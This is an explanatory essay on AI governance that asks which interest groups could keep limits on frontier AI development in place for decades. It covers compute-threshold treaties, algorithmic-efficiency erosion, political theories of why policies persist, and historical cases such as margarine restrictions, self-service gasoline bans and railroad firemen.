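# Which Interest Groups Could Sustain Limits on Frontier AI for Decades

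## What is being restrained, and what would decades of restraint require?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. In late 2026, a few companies in the United States and China, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of that work. A restraint on frontier AI is a rule or agreement that stops or slows the development of such models, while a use limit governs where or how people may use existing technology. A ban on AI therapy is a use limit because it keeps chatbots out of one occupation but leaves their makers free to train better ones. A law against training any model above a certain size is a restraint because it bars everyone from building the better models.

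The difference matters a lot politically, because an association of therapists could get everything it wants from the first law and have no reason to spend money on the second. Many groups dislike some use of AI, but their number is a poor guide to how many would work for a restraint.

An interest group consists of people or organizations with a shared stake in a policy who can act on it together. Interests are concentrated when a few holders each have a great deal at stake and can organize easily, and diffuse when very many people each have a little at stake and seldom organize. The costs of restraining frontier AI fall on a small number of companies and their investors. The main intended benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, is spread over everybody, and no one gets a larger share of it by lobbying. To last for decades, a restraint needs supporters with a durable interest, which is a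 stake that survives changes of government, offers of compensation and changes in the technology.

### Forms of restraint

By late 2026, four forms of restraint were under discussion. One was a training compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of computing operations anyone may use to train one model, with inspectors monitoring the specialized chips that perform them.

Another proposed limit is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has 71,390 signatures, calls for a ban that would not be lifted before there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

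A moratorium on data center construction would limit the buildings that house the chips. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. bill, would halt construction and upgrades until Congress passes a set of safeguards and expressly ends the moratorium.

Companies can also slow or stop voluntarily. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that each lab adopt "common limits" and not cross them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded on Anthropic's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with data and some reservations.

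### The regime in "The Closing Window"

The compute threshold has the most detailed design, which shows how much continuing work a restraint involves. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments that decided to restrain AI later would still be able to. The regime it considers follows a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty's drafters have in mind a halt of "potentially decades" and describe their numbers as best guesses. Both works come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers favor such a halt, and Barnett is a co-author of the treaty.

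The draft prohibits training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the facility, and runs below 10²² need no approval. The ceiling is deliberately below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ by then. The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore treat any unauthorized development that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A prohibition on superintelligence would probably need a similar proxy, because inspectors can't measure a developer's intentions.

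A ceiling on operations is hard to enforce unless someone knows where the chips are. The draft gives governments 120 days to move every large cluster into declared, monitored facilities. "Large" means more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring is too slow for a forbidden run.

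New chips would be monitored from the factory until they are installed. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few firms are involved. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the most advanced lithography machines that chip factories use.

Limits on research are the most intrusive element. Barnett expects that governments would need some of them to restrain AI for more than a few months. The draft treaty restricts work that makes general-purpose training much cheaper, spreads training over scattered small clusters, or yields better AI chips. It does not restrict applied work such as medical diagnosis. Each country would have an agency keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. Inspectors could interview scientists and track where they work. The drafters estimate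 that the top AI companies have a research staff of about 5,000, few enough people to track.

Mutual verification would let each government believe that its rivals comply. It includes continuous monitoring inside data centers and, with 24 hours' notice, up to 20 inspections a year of suspected sites in any one country. Barnett warns that major powers may refuse such verification.

The limits target training because the use of a finished model is much harder to police. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, fit in about a terabyte, and no one can prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

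Consolidation is the only one of these elements that resembles a one-time expense, and even it creates a register of chips that each government must update every 90 days. Tracking chip production, watching researchers and inspecting data centers all require staff every year for as long as the restraint lasts. Scher and colleagues would have the members of the treaty body's executive council, at first only the United States and China, pay for its regular budget. Congress could then leave the inspectorate badly underfunded with a single budget, without repealing anything. Each government would also pay for its own research agency and intelligence work. Companies would have to open their code and training data to inspectors and switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

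The threshold takes few resources to keep in law, but it needs the most defending because it directly blocks the companies' plans. Supporters would also have to defend research limits against scientists and universities, and inspections against military services with their own data centers.

Such institutions also take time to build. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual template for an AI inspectorate, did not have a model agreement on inspections until thirteen years after its founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

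### Why a fixed ceiling loses force

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a ceiling that stays at one number permits more capable models every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to the number of training operations, F:

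C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year while k stays constant, developers can reach the same score with exp(Δb/k) times fewer operations. The team found an average k of 0.168 across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. That gives exp(0.297/0.168), or about a sixfold saving each year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives an older, lower figure of threefold.

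If the number of operations a model needs falls by a factor of g each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁶/gᵗ after t years, so small differences in g compound. The starting figure is realistic, since Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the models it had released that year used no more than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, called this disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computation.

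| Saving per year | Operations needed after ten years | Falls below the 10²⁴ ceiling | Falls below the 10²² reporting line | Training time on one H100 after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.7 × 10²¹ | after 4.2 years | after 8.4 years | about 20 days |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | after 2.6 years | after 5.1 years | about half an hour |

The last column uses the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Hardware also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the same money would buy nearly fourteen times as much computation after ten years.

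These figures are extrapolated from a formula, and there are good reasons to doubt the far end, including the half-hour in the table. The sixfold rate is uncertain, since Ho and colleagues' estimates for the three model families ranged from no saving to a fiftyfold one. They also assumed that the rate is the same at every scale of training because they lacked the data to test this. It may well not be, since many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, and some do harm at small scale. Savings measured on runs of 10²⁵ operations may therefore shrink long before runs get down to 10¹⁸.

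Other evidence suggests faster erosion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from an outside investigation of Anthropic that AI has probably already doubled the pace of capability progress there. Progress can also jump with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

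Limits on research are meant to slow these savings in training compute, and they might succeed. If, for illustration, they cut the yearly saving to 1.5-fold, the compute needed to match today's 10²⁶ model would stay above the 10²⁴ ceiling for about eleven years, which is much better than three or four but still short of decades.

A freeze on computing power alone has the same problem. Frontier capability has been rising by about 0.55 points a year on the scale that Ho and colleagues use, and they estimate that it would still rise by about 0.3 points a year if training computation were held constant. Even if a moratorium on new data centers worked as its sponsors hope, progress might continue at about half its recent rate.

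### What supporters would have to do

Supporters of a threshold must therefore keep winning after the first vote. To keep the same models out of reach, they would have to get the ceiling cut each year to a third of its previous level at the slower rate, or to a sixth at the faster one.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can tighten the threshold at once in an emergency. The earlier, looser threshold returns after thirty days unless the executive council approves the change, which either the United States or China can veto. A legislature could try to avoid repeated fights by writing a schedule of cuts into the original law, but it would have to guess how fast algorithms will improve, and published estimates range from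 no improvement to sixtyfold a year.

The cuts also cannot go on indefinitely. Ten of them at the sixfold rate would lower the ceiling to about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, which a single H100 performs in 17 seconds. Well before then, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. A rule that at first applied to a handful of companies would extend to universities and small firms, and eventually to owners of ordinary computers, whom Scher and colleagues do not think it right to monitor at all. Each extension would give the opponents of restraint new allies. Much of the tightening would therefore have to come from restrictions on research, and the restricted categories need constant revision as the field changes.

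Supporters of a lasting restraint thus have four jobs:

1. Enact it.
2. Enforce it, which means paying for inspectors and acting on what they find.
3. Tighten it as algorithms and chips improve.
4. Defend it against repeal.

The jobs require different strengths. A mass campaign may win a vote when the public is alarmed, but noticing that a quarterly chip register is missing takes an organization with permanent staff and a legal right to see the register. Tightening the limits requires technical knowledge and the ability to win an argument about a number most voters have never heard of.

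Defending limits on frontier AI against repeal is unusually demanding because the effects of a lapse may be permanent. Barnett rates both algorithmic progress and the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A government that repeals a tax can restore it a few years later at the old rate, but if a restraint on frontier AI lapses for two years and developers train the models it was meant to prevent, reenacting the rule will not remove them.

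## Why do some policies last for decades?

Research on lasting policies offers two main explanations. A policy may last because some group profits from it and works to keep it, or because hardly anyone pays attention to it once it has passed. Which explanation is right matters a good deal for frontier AI, because limits on it would have wealthy opponents and draw wide attention.

### Why small groups out-organize the public

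People in a large group usually won't act together on a shared interest, even when they all agree on the goal and how to reach it, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A tariff raises the price of a crop for every farmer who grows it, including those who paid nothing to the farm lobby, and one farmer's dues will almost never decide whether the tariff passes. A self-interested farmer therefore keeps the money and hopes the others pay.

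The size of the group changes this calculation. As Olson explained in a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), each member of a group of n identical members gets 1/n of whatever its own effort wins for the group. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $1 million and would bring the group $20 million. In an industry of two firms, each would gain $10 million, so either would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. Among a million consumers, each would gain $20, so no one would pay for it.

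Even in small groups, members tend to contribute less than would be best for the group, and the member with the most at stake carries most of the burden. Olson saw this pattern in military alliances and cartels. For AI, it means that one company with a large enough stake will fight a cap on training even if its competitors contribute nothing.

Large groups can organize too, if they have what Olson called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Some unions have made membership a condition of employment. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer journals, certification, referrals and insurance. American farm organizations got most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that farm cooperatives paid. People join for the job or the insurance, and their dues also pay for lobbyists, so political power is a by-product of the organization's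 other activities.

Such arrangements take a long time and some ingenuity to build, which gives old organizations an advantage over new ones. People who are already well placed can also build them more easily. The unemployed have no workplace to picket and no job that could depend on membership. Consumers are also poorly organized, and there is no major country where most of them belong to an organization that works mainly for consumers.

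Everyone who would be safer under limits on frontier AI belongs to the largest possible group of this kind, and Olson's argument predicts that they will contribute very little. But Olson acknowledged that his theory was "not particularly useful" for religious and philanthropic groups, whose members often want to help people other than themselves. Some campaigners for limits on AI also act from conviction, and a theory of self-interest is a poor guide to how long they will continue.

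### Who pays, who benefits and who joins forces

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether few or many people bear the costs and whether few or many receive the benefits. Each combination produces a different kind of politics.

| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A few people pay | Interest-group politics: two organized sides fight, as unions and employers do over labor law | Entrepreneurial politics: an organized industry resists a rule that helps everyone a little, such as a car safety standard |
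| Many people pay | Client politics: a small group receives a benefit that costs each taxpayer very little, such as a crop subsidy | Majoritarian politics: most people pay and most expect to gain, as with Social Security |

A restraint on frontier AI falls in the same cell of Wilson's typology as car safety. Wilson thought such laws pass when a skilled advocate, a policy entrepreneur, uses a scandal or disaster to rouse the public. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s, and American car makers still have to meet federal safety standards, so a law can last despite organized opposition. But the years after enactment are difficult because the public moves on to other matters while the industry's lawyers keep dealing with the regulator, which is how regulatory capture can begin.

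In client politics, the beneficiaries of a policy watch over it closely, while the people who pay for it barely notice it. This helps explain why American farm programs designed for poor farmers continued long after the recipients had become far wealthier than the taxpayers who support them. Supporters of a restraint on AI therefore have a reason to look for a group that would gain a lot from it. With such a group on their side, the contest would look more like the one over labor law, where each side has a permanent organization.

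The economist Bruce Yandle argued in "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983) that lasting regulation tends to have both moral and financial supporters. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for religious reasons. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked the bans because they closed legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, and the bootleggers had a financial interest in keeping the bans.

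However, Baptists wanted people to drink less, while their bootlegger allies wanted people to drink as much as before but buy from a different seller. A group that profits from a rule will support the version that is profitable. For AI, this could easily be a limit on use, or a licensing system that keeps out small competitors and lets the largest companies keep building stronger models. A campaign that recruits such an ally may get a durable law that does not restrain frontier AI development.

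### How a policy can create its own defenders

An interest group's strength does not fully explain why a policy persists. If farmers are strong enough to keep a subsidy, they are presumably strong enough to obtain it, so the subsidy would exist today whatever legislators had decided in the past. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) argues that adopting a policy can itself change later politics, because people make sunk investments to take advantage of the policy and will then pay more to keep it than they would have paid to get it.

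Their model has one firm, two sectors and two periods. A policy, such as a subsidy, favors sector B. The firm can operate in either sector but pays a cost, s, each time it moves. The model takes the policy in the first period as given. At the start of the second period, the firm can offer the policymaker a contribution for enacting the policy. The policymaker weighs this money against the total wealth of society, which is the firm's profit minus the policy's cost to citizens. Then the firm chooses its sector.

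For an illustration, let the firm earn 10 in sector A. In sector B it earns 14 with the policy and 7 without it. Moving costs 2, the policy costs citizens 9, and the policymaker gives equal weight to personal gain and social wealth. With πA for the profit in sector A and πB for the profit in sector B under the policy, the most that the firm would pay for the policy in the second period depends on where it already is:

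In sector A: πB − s − πA = 14 − 2 − 10 = 2

In sector B: πB + s − πA = 14 + 2 − 10 = 6

The difference is always twice the moving cost. A firm in sector A would have to pay to move before it could benefit, while a firm in sector B has already paid to move and would have to pay again if the policy ended.

The policymaker's price also depends on the firm's location, because the price has to make up for the social wealth that the policy destroys.

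| | Firm still in sector A | Firm already in sector B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's profit with the policy | 14 − 2 = 12 | 14 |
| Firm's profit without it | 10 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Most the firm would pay | 2 | 6 |
| Social wealth with the policy | 12 − 9 = 3 | 14 − 9 = 5 |
| Social wealth without it | 10 | 8 |
| Least the policymaker would accept | 7 | 3 |
| Result | No policy | The policy continues |

A firm still in sector A won't pay 7 for something worth 2 to it, but a firm in sector B will pay 3 for something worth 6, even though society would be better off without the policy.

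It remains to show that the early policy determines where the firm ends up. Suppose that it starts in sector A. If the policy is in force in the first period, moving to B brings 12 in that period and 11 in the next, after the contribution of 3. The total of 23 beats the 20 it would earn by staying. If there is no policy in the first period, the same move brings only 5 and then 11, so the firm stays where it is and never lobbies. The policy therefore exists in the second period only if it existed in the first. (A firm that happened to start in sector B without the policy would earn 18 whether it left or stayed, so these numbers do not settle its choice.)

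The policy lasts in this example only because moving is costly. If moving were free, the firm would pay at most 4 for the policy and the policymaker would want 5, wherever the firm was. Coate and Morris therefore expect policies to last longest when they lead people to invest the most.

The policymaker also has to be neither too honest nor too corrupt. With the other numbers unchanged, a policymaker who would give up less than half a unit of social wealth for a unit of personal gain would charge more than the firm could afford. One who would give up more than 3.5 units would sell the policy even to a firm still in sector A, so the firm's history would make no difference.

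### What could break the effect

The model assumes that citizens do not lobby, because each loses too little from the policy to make a campaign worthwhile. Coate and Morris take this assumption from Olson and say that their theory "critically depends upon it." Organized citizens could bid against the firm. In the example, they would lose 9 from the policy, while the firm can offer at most 6 and the policymaker requires 3 of that as compensation, so citizens could end the policy by offering slightly more than 3.

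This assumption suits a farm subsidy much better than limits on frontier AI. The companies that bear most of the cost of such limits are few, rich and already organized, so the beneficiaries would have to outbid them every time. The model also excludes the possibility that citizens respond to a bad policy by electing someone harder to influence.

A second weakness appears when several firms share the benefit. Suppose six firms would each pay up to 1 to keep the policy. Together they could afford the price of 3, but none would pay it alone, so if each expects the others to do nothing, no one pays and the policy ends. Coate and Morris show that the firms may also share the cost, and then the policy survives. People with sunk investments therefore have a reason to defend a policy, but they also need an organization to do it.

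Compensation can also end a policy if money is all that its beneficiaries want. In the example, the firm in sector B gains 6 from a policy that costs citizens 9. If the government could hand the firm 6 instead, the firm would be as well off as before and citizens would save 3. Coate and Morris find that a cheaper way of paying the firm can replace the policy if there is a limit to how much the policymaker will take from citizens. Without such a limit, the firm can get both the policy and the payment.

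Coate and Morris also note that before a technology is invented, it is as if a policy against it were already in place. People who trained for a job before AI could do it invested under those conditions, so they have a reason to want an actual law once the technology arrives. Likewise, a company that builds data centers to train larger models invests while there is no limit, and the more it has spent, the more it will pay to prevent one. Delaying a limit therefore strengthens the opposition to it.

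Persistence can even prevent a policy from passing. In the model, a politician may reject a measure that would help everyone for now, because it will remain in place after it has become harmful. A legislator who would accept a two-year pause on AI training might vote against it, expecting it to outlast the two years.

Temporary pressure can also have permanent effects. Coate and Morris give the example of a lender that makes a loan conditional on ending a subsidy. A subsidized firm then leaves the sector, and when the condition expires, it no longer has enough at stake to bring the subsidy back. If a restraint on AI depended on supporters like this firm, suspending it for a few years could leave no one willing to pay to restore it.

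### Evidence from close referendums

The model shows that a policy can create its own defenders, but not how often this happens. Freitas-Groff's paper *Persistence in Policy*, which he summarizes in *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter* (2023), measured how much whether a policy passed still matters decades later. He traced the history of more than 800 American state policies that voters narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900.

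Comparing all winning policies with all losing ones would be misleading, because winners are generally more popular and many would be in force today even if they had lost the first vote. A regression discontinuity design avoids this problem by comparing cases just above and just below a cutoff. A measure with 50.5 percent of the vote had almost the same support as one with 49.5 percent, and rain on election day might have reversed either result. If measures that barely passed and measures that barely failed look very different decades later, the vote's outcome is probably the reason. Freitas-Groff used votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, which is usually 50 percent.

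A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. The effect of passing was also more than 40 percentage points after 20 and 40 years. The gap starts at 100 points the day after the vote and shrinks by about 60 over the century. Only about 20 of those points come from policies that passed but were no longer in force. The other 40 come from policies that failed at first but passed later, mostly within the first few years or decades. Voters and legislators rarely remove an old policy and are considerably more likely to adopt one they once rejected.

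Policies don't seem to last merely because they are too trivial for anyone to bother repealing. Freitas-Groff rated each policy's importance and looked at official projections of its effect on the state's budget, and neither predicted how long the effect of passing would last. The effect was larger when he left out policies that had arguably become obsolete. The results were similar across topics and political leanings. He found the same pattern in acts of Congress, state legislation and referendums abroad, though the samples for Congress and other countries were much smaller and covered less time.

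He attributes persistence to fading attention. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then returns to normal. Repeal requires someone to take the matter up again, and usually no one does. He sees no sign that voters come around to a policy once it is law, or that policies "create their own support over time."

### Investment or inattention?

That last finding fits poorly with Coate and Morris's explanation. If sunk investment were the usual reason policies persist, they should gain defenders as people adapt to them, and those that attract a lot of investment should last longer than those that attract little. Policies on different topics surely attract different amounts of investment, yet Freitas-Groff calls the effect "remarkably uniform."

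The test is indirect, because a policy's projected cost to the state is a weak measure of what its beneficiaries have spent to adapt to it. The theory also does not require the public to come to support the policy, since in the model a single firm keeps it alive by paying a politician. Freitas-Groff also says he has few observations of any one kind of policy, so an average over 800 policies could hide some that survived because a few firms had a great deal to lose.

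Fading attention is still the better explanation for ordinary policies, because it fits the uniform results and accounts for the survival of policies with no obvious beneficiary. But the two explanations apply at different points in a policy's life. Attention determines whether anyone attacks the policy, and investment helps determine who will defend it if they do. A policy that opponents attack every year needs supporters who will defend it every year, while a forgotten one needs none. It therefore matters whether a restraint on frontier AI could be forgotten.

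### Why a restraint on AI could not rely on inattention

Freitas-Groff found that policies were less persistent if they directly affected many people or received a lot of news coverage before the election campaign. The difference was not dramatic, but he thinks it could matter in extreme cases. Frontier AI looks like an extreme case, since limits would affect a very large number of users and the subject is constantly in the news.

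If a limit on frontier AI worked, public interest in it might decline. There would be fewer striking new models to report on, and voters might come to treat the limit as a normal part of the law. The companies would stay interested, because the limit would forbid the product they most want to build. They could then become the only group still dealing with the regulator, which would make regulatory capture more likely.

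There are also hints in the data that policies last less well when legislators can easily adjust them. In Congress, proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form, and taxes showed a similar pattern. A training compute threshold is about as easy to adjust as a policy can be, because it is a number. Opponents who could not repeal a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations could ask for 10²⁵ instead, and then for exemptions, such as one for medical research. The same flexibility would help supporters after a defeat, because they could propose a higher ceiling and try to lower it later.

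The 80 percent figure means less for AI than it seems to. Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in force if the law still contained it "or a version of it," and he warns that a policy can stop mattering while it is still in place, naming transformative AI as a possible cause. By his measure, a ceiling that nobody changed for a century would count as in force the whole time, even though better algorithms might let developers match today's frontier models beneath it within three or four years.

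Inertia becomes a disadvantage once supporters have to tighten the rule. It protects whatever the law already says, so a legislature that does nothing leaves the old limit in place while algorithms improve. If supporters need a new vote every year and have a 90 percent chance of winning each one, their chance of winning ten in a row is about 35 percent. By comparison, the policies that narrowly won in the referendum study disappeared at an average rate of about one in 450 a year.

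Automatic cuts, whether scheduled in the original law or left to an agency, would make inertia favor restraint again, because opponents rather than supporters would need a new vote. An agency with that power would attract lobbying, but defending automatic cuts would still be much easier than winning the same argument every year.

An international restraint ends if either side leaves, a further problem that state referendums cannot capture. If two governments each had an independent 80 percent chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that both would keep it would be only 64 percent. In practice the chances would not be independent, since one government's departure would give the other a strong reason to leave too.

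### Four tests for an interest group

So a restraint on frontier AI will probably need active supporters for as long as it lasts. Four questions help to judge whether a group could be one of them.

1. Does it gain from a limit on development itself? Bootleggers supported Sunday closing and had no interest in temperance, and a group that only wants AI out of its own workplace may likewise stop at a use limit.

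2. Can it organize and pay? A group needs small numbers, selective incentives or unusually strong convictions. It also needs money and staff in quiet years, when the public is thinking about something else.

3. Can opponents buy it off? A group that wants income may accept income from another source, and AI companies that expect large profits from stronger models can afford to offer a lot. People who object to the danger, or who think that building such systems is wrong, are harder to compensate, since a payment does nothing about what worries them.

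4. Does it keep its power as AI advances? The firm in Coate and Morris's model is as strong in the second period as in the first, but a union whose members lose their jobs to AI also loses its dues and its ability to strike. The industry on the other side may meanwhile grow richer and more useful to the government. A strict restraint would slow both changes, so a group of this kind has the best chance of defending a limit that takes effect while its members still have their jobs.

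## Which producers and workers have kept a technology restricted?

People who earn their living from an older product or method have a concentrated interest in holding back its replacement, and many of them are already organized. Some have succeeded for a generation or more. The dairy industry's campaign against margarine was probably the longest of this kind in North America. The industry won federal laws against margarine in 1886 and kept its last major restriction, in Quebec, until 2008.

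### Margarine

A French chemist invented margarine in 1869 as a cheap alternative to butter. In 1886, under pressure from dairy farmers, Congress taxed it at two cents a pound and imposed annual fees of $600 on manufacturers, $480 on wholesalers and $48 on retailers. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Repealing the Taxes on Oleomargarine* (1949), the bill's Senate sponsor openly said he wanted to control the industry, not raise revenue. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue enforced this protection for dairy farmers at taxpayers' expense, with the help of a chemist and a microscopist. The National Archives' *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Oleomargarine* (2015) describes fines of $50 to $100 for dealers who knowingly bought unstamped or untaxed margarine.

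Much of the fight was about color. Margarine is naturally close to white, so manufacturers dyed it yellow, and some dishonest grocers sold it as butter, which gave the dairy industry a respectable argument about fraud. In 1902 Congress raised the tax on dyed margarine to ten cents a pound. Some manufacturers switched to oils that were already yellow, and in 1931 Congress extended the tax to all yellow margarine. *Wisconsin legislators want to tighten the state's margarine laws* (Pulley, 2025) reports that thirty-two states banned yellow margarine. Companies sold white margarine with separate dye, which families mixed in at home.

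The dairy industry also had to keep tightening its rule as the technology changed, but it had decades to do so. A fixed ceiling on training compute could become much less effective in three or four years.

A change in ingredients eventually split the farmers. Early margarine was mostly beef fat, but by the 1940s manufacturers were using soybean and cottonseed oil from American farms. Midwestern members of Congress now represented soybean growers as well as dairy farmers, and they stopped voting as a bloc, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Tax Reform with a Side of Margarine*. Many families had also grown used to margarine during the Depression and wartime rationing. Congress repealed the taxes in 1950, when they were bringing in an estimated $16 million a year.

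The repeal left states free to ban yellow margarine, and the rules lasted longest where dairy farming was strongest. Minnesota kept its ban until 1963 and Wisconsin until 1967. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Chapter 42, Laws of 1967* (1967) legalized yellow margarine but softened the loss for the dairy industry by taxing the product at 5¼ cents a pound for five years and providing up to $5 million for a dairy and animal science building and research center at the state university.

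Dairy farmers remain interested in restricting margarine. Wisconsin restaurants still may not serve yellow margarine in place of table butter unless the customer asks for it. In November 2025, after farmers complained about margarine in school meals, 16 state legislators from both parties proposed extending the state's restrictions to schools.

Canada's rules were even stricter and lasted longer, according to *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter* (Dupré, 1999). The federal government banned margarine in 1886 and, apart from a few years around the First World War, kept the ban until the Supreme Court struck it down in 1948. Quebec passed its own ban the next year, and later allowed margarine only if it was not the color of butter. *Quebec Turns Yellow* (Prepared Foods, 2008) reports that provincial inspectors seized 72 tubs of yellow margarine from four Wal-Mart stores in 2005.

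Quebec ended its ban on yellow margarine after pressure from Alberta, whose farmers grow canola for margarine and which complained under a trade agreement among the provinces. The Agreement on Internal Trade's *Report of the Article 1704 Panel* (2005) records that Unilever spent $1.2 million a year complying with the ban, and that industry groups estimated lost sales at $17 million to $19 million a year. The panel told Quebec to repeal the ban by September 2005, but the province waited until 2008. Alberta Farmer Express' *Quebec to lift yellow margarine ban* (2008) reported that Quebec's dairy federation had by then decided not to fight the repeal, because butter's share of the market seemed secure.

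People kept buying margarine despite these restrictions. While the color rule was in force, margarine had 57 percent of Quebec's combined butter and margarine market by volume, compared with 66 percent nationally. A restriction that slows a rival product a little can satisfy its supporters for a century, but a restraint that slowed frontier AI only a little would fail at its purpose.

### Self-service gasoline

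In January 1949 Irving Reingold opened a gas station in Hackensack, New Jersey, where drivers could pump their own gas and pay less. Rival station owners lobbied for a ban. A bill was before the legislature by the end of March and the governor signed it in June, according to *Why doesn't NJ pump gas?*, a history of the dispute. Supporters of the ban said self-service was a fire hazard, a claim that was more plausible with the pumps of the time than it is now.

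Johnson and Romeo (2000), in *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market*, counted 23 states with bans on self-service gasoline in 1968. By 1992 only New Jersey and Oregon still had them, and stations there had margins about three to five cents per gallon higher than elsewhere. The bans had done little for the small stations their supporters had said they wanted to protect.

Oregon banned self-service gasoline in 1951. Voters kept the ban by 597,970 to 440,824 in a 1982 referendum, but the legislature allowed self-service in rural counties by 2018 and statewide in August 2023. New Jersey's ban is still in force. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) describes fines of $50 to $250 for a first offense and $500 for later ones, aimed mainly at stations. About 7,000 attendants work in the state for around $16 an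 hour, and they also stop drivers who reach for the pump.

New Jersey's ban on self-service gas has outlasted the interest that produced it. The state's gas station association now wants a self-service option, as fuel companies did in Oregon, where they complained that they could not find enough attendants. The attendants are poorly paid and do not seem to be a powerful lobby. But the public likes the ban. News 12 (2026) reported that Fairleigh Dickinson University found 63 percent of New Jersey voters in favor of full service in 2012 and 64 percent in favor of the ban in June 2026. Support was highest among voters aged 30 and under.

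Oregonians and New Jerseyans have given fairly similar answers to similar questions about self-service gas, so the polls don't show that only Oregonians changed their minds. Polls taken in 2021 found more than 60 percent of Oregonians in favor of an option to pump their own gas, according to the Rogue Valley Times' *Oregon self-serve gas bill will become law* (2023). When Monmouth University asked New Jersey residents about a self-service option with full service guaranteed, 54 percent were in favor, as InsiderNJ's *New Poll Proves New Jersey Wants Choice at the Pump* reported. Both questions were about allowing an option, which is different from asking whether to keep a ban.

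A better explanation may be that Oregon changed its law in stages. Legislators had a practical reason to exempt rural counties first, because remote stations closed at night, and several years of self-service there made the fire argument hard to defend. The 2023 law also limited self-service to half of a station's pumps, so drivers who liked attendants lost little. New Jersey is small and densely populated, and had no obvious place to start with a similar exemption. Its ban has also become part of the state's identity, with bumper stickers that read "Jersey Girls Don't Pump Gas."

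Few drivers have much reason to object. The Knee Regulatory Research Center expects repeal to lower prices by about 4.4 cents a gallon, which would save someone who buys 500 gallons a year $22. The extra cost is also hard to notice because gas in New Jersey has been cheaper than in New York and Pennsylvania for other reasons.

### Workers who accepted a buyout

Workers can hold a technology back without a law if they can shut down the business that wants to use it. Three American unions did this in the twentieth century, and each dispute ended with protection for the workers who already had jobs.

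On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the fire and tended the boiler. A diesel has neither, but in 1937 the firemen's union won an agreement that kept firemen on most diesels, arguing that a second person in the cab made trains safer. Few diesels were running then, so the promise cost the railroads little. By the late 1950s diesels had replaced nearly all steam engines, and the railroads claimed that outdated work rules, the best known of which kept firemen on diesels, cost them more than $500 million a year.

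The union enforced the arrangement through its contracts and the threat of a strike, and some states also required a minimum crew by law. In 1963 Congress ordered arbitration to prevent a national strike. The arbitrators let the railroads eliminate up to 90 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service, mostly by attrition. Firemen with ten or more years of service could stay, and the rest were offered other work or severance pay. The dispute resumed when the award expired, and a 1972 agreement phased out the remaining jobs by attrition. The union had kept firemen on diesels for 35 years without slowing the spread of diesels.

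Longshoremen on the West Coast had more control over the technology itself. From the 1930s their union limited the weight of each load, set a minimum crew size for each job and required some cargo to be handled twice. Shippers paid for the extra labor and passed on what they could to customers. By the late 1950s the union's president, Harry Bridges, had concluded that machines would come anyway and that members should give up their work rules in exchange for money while employers would still pay.

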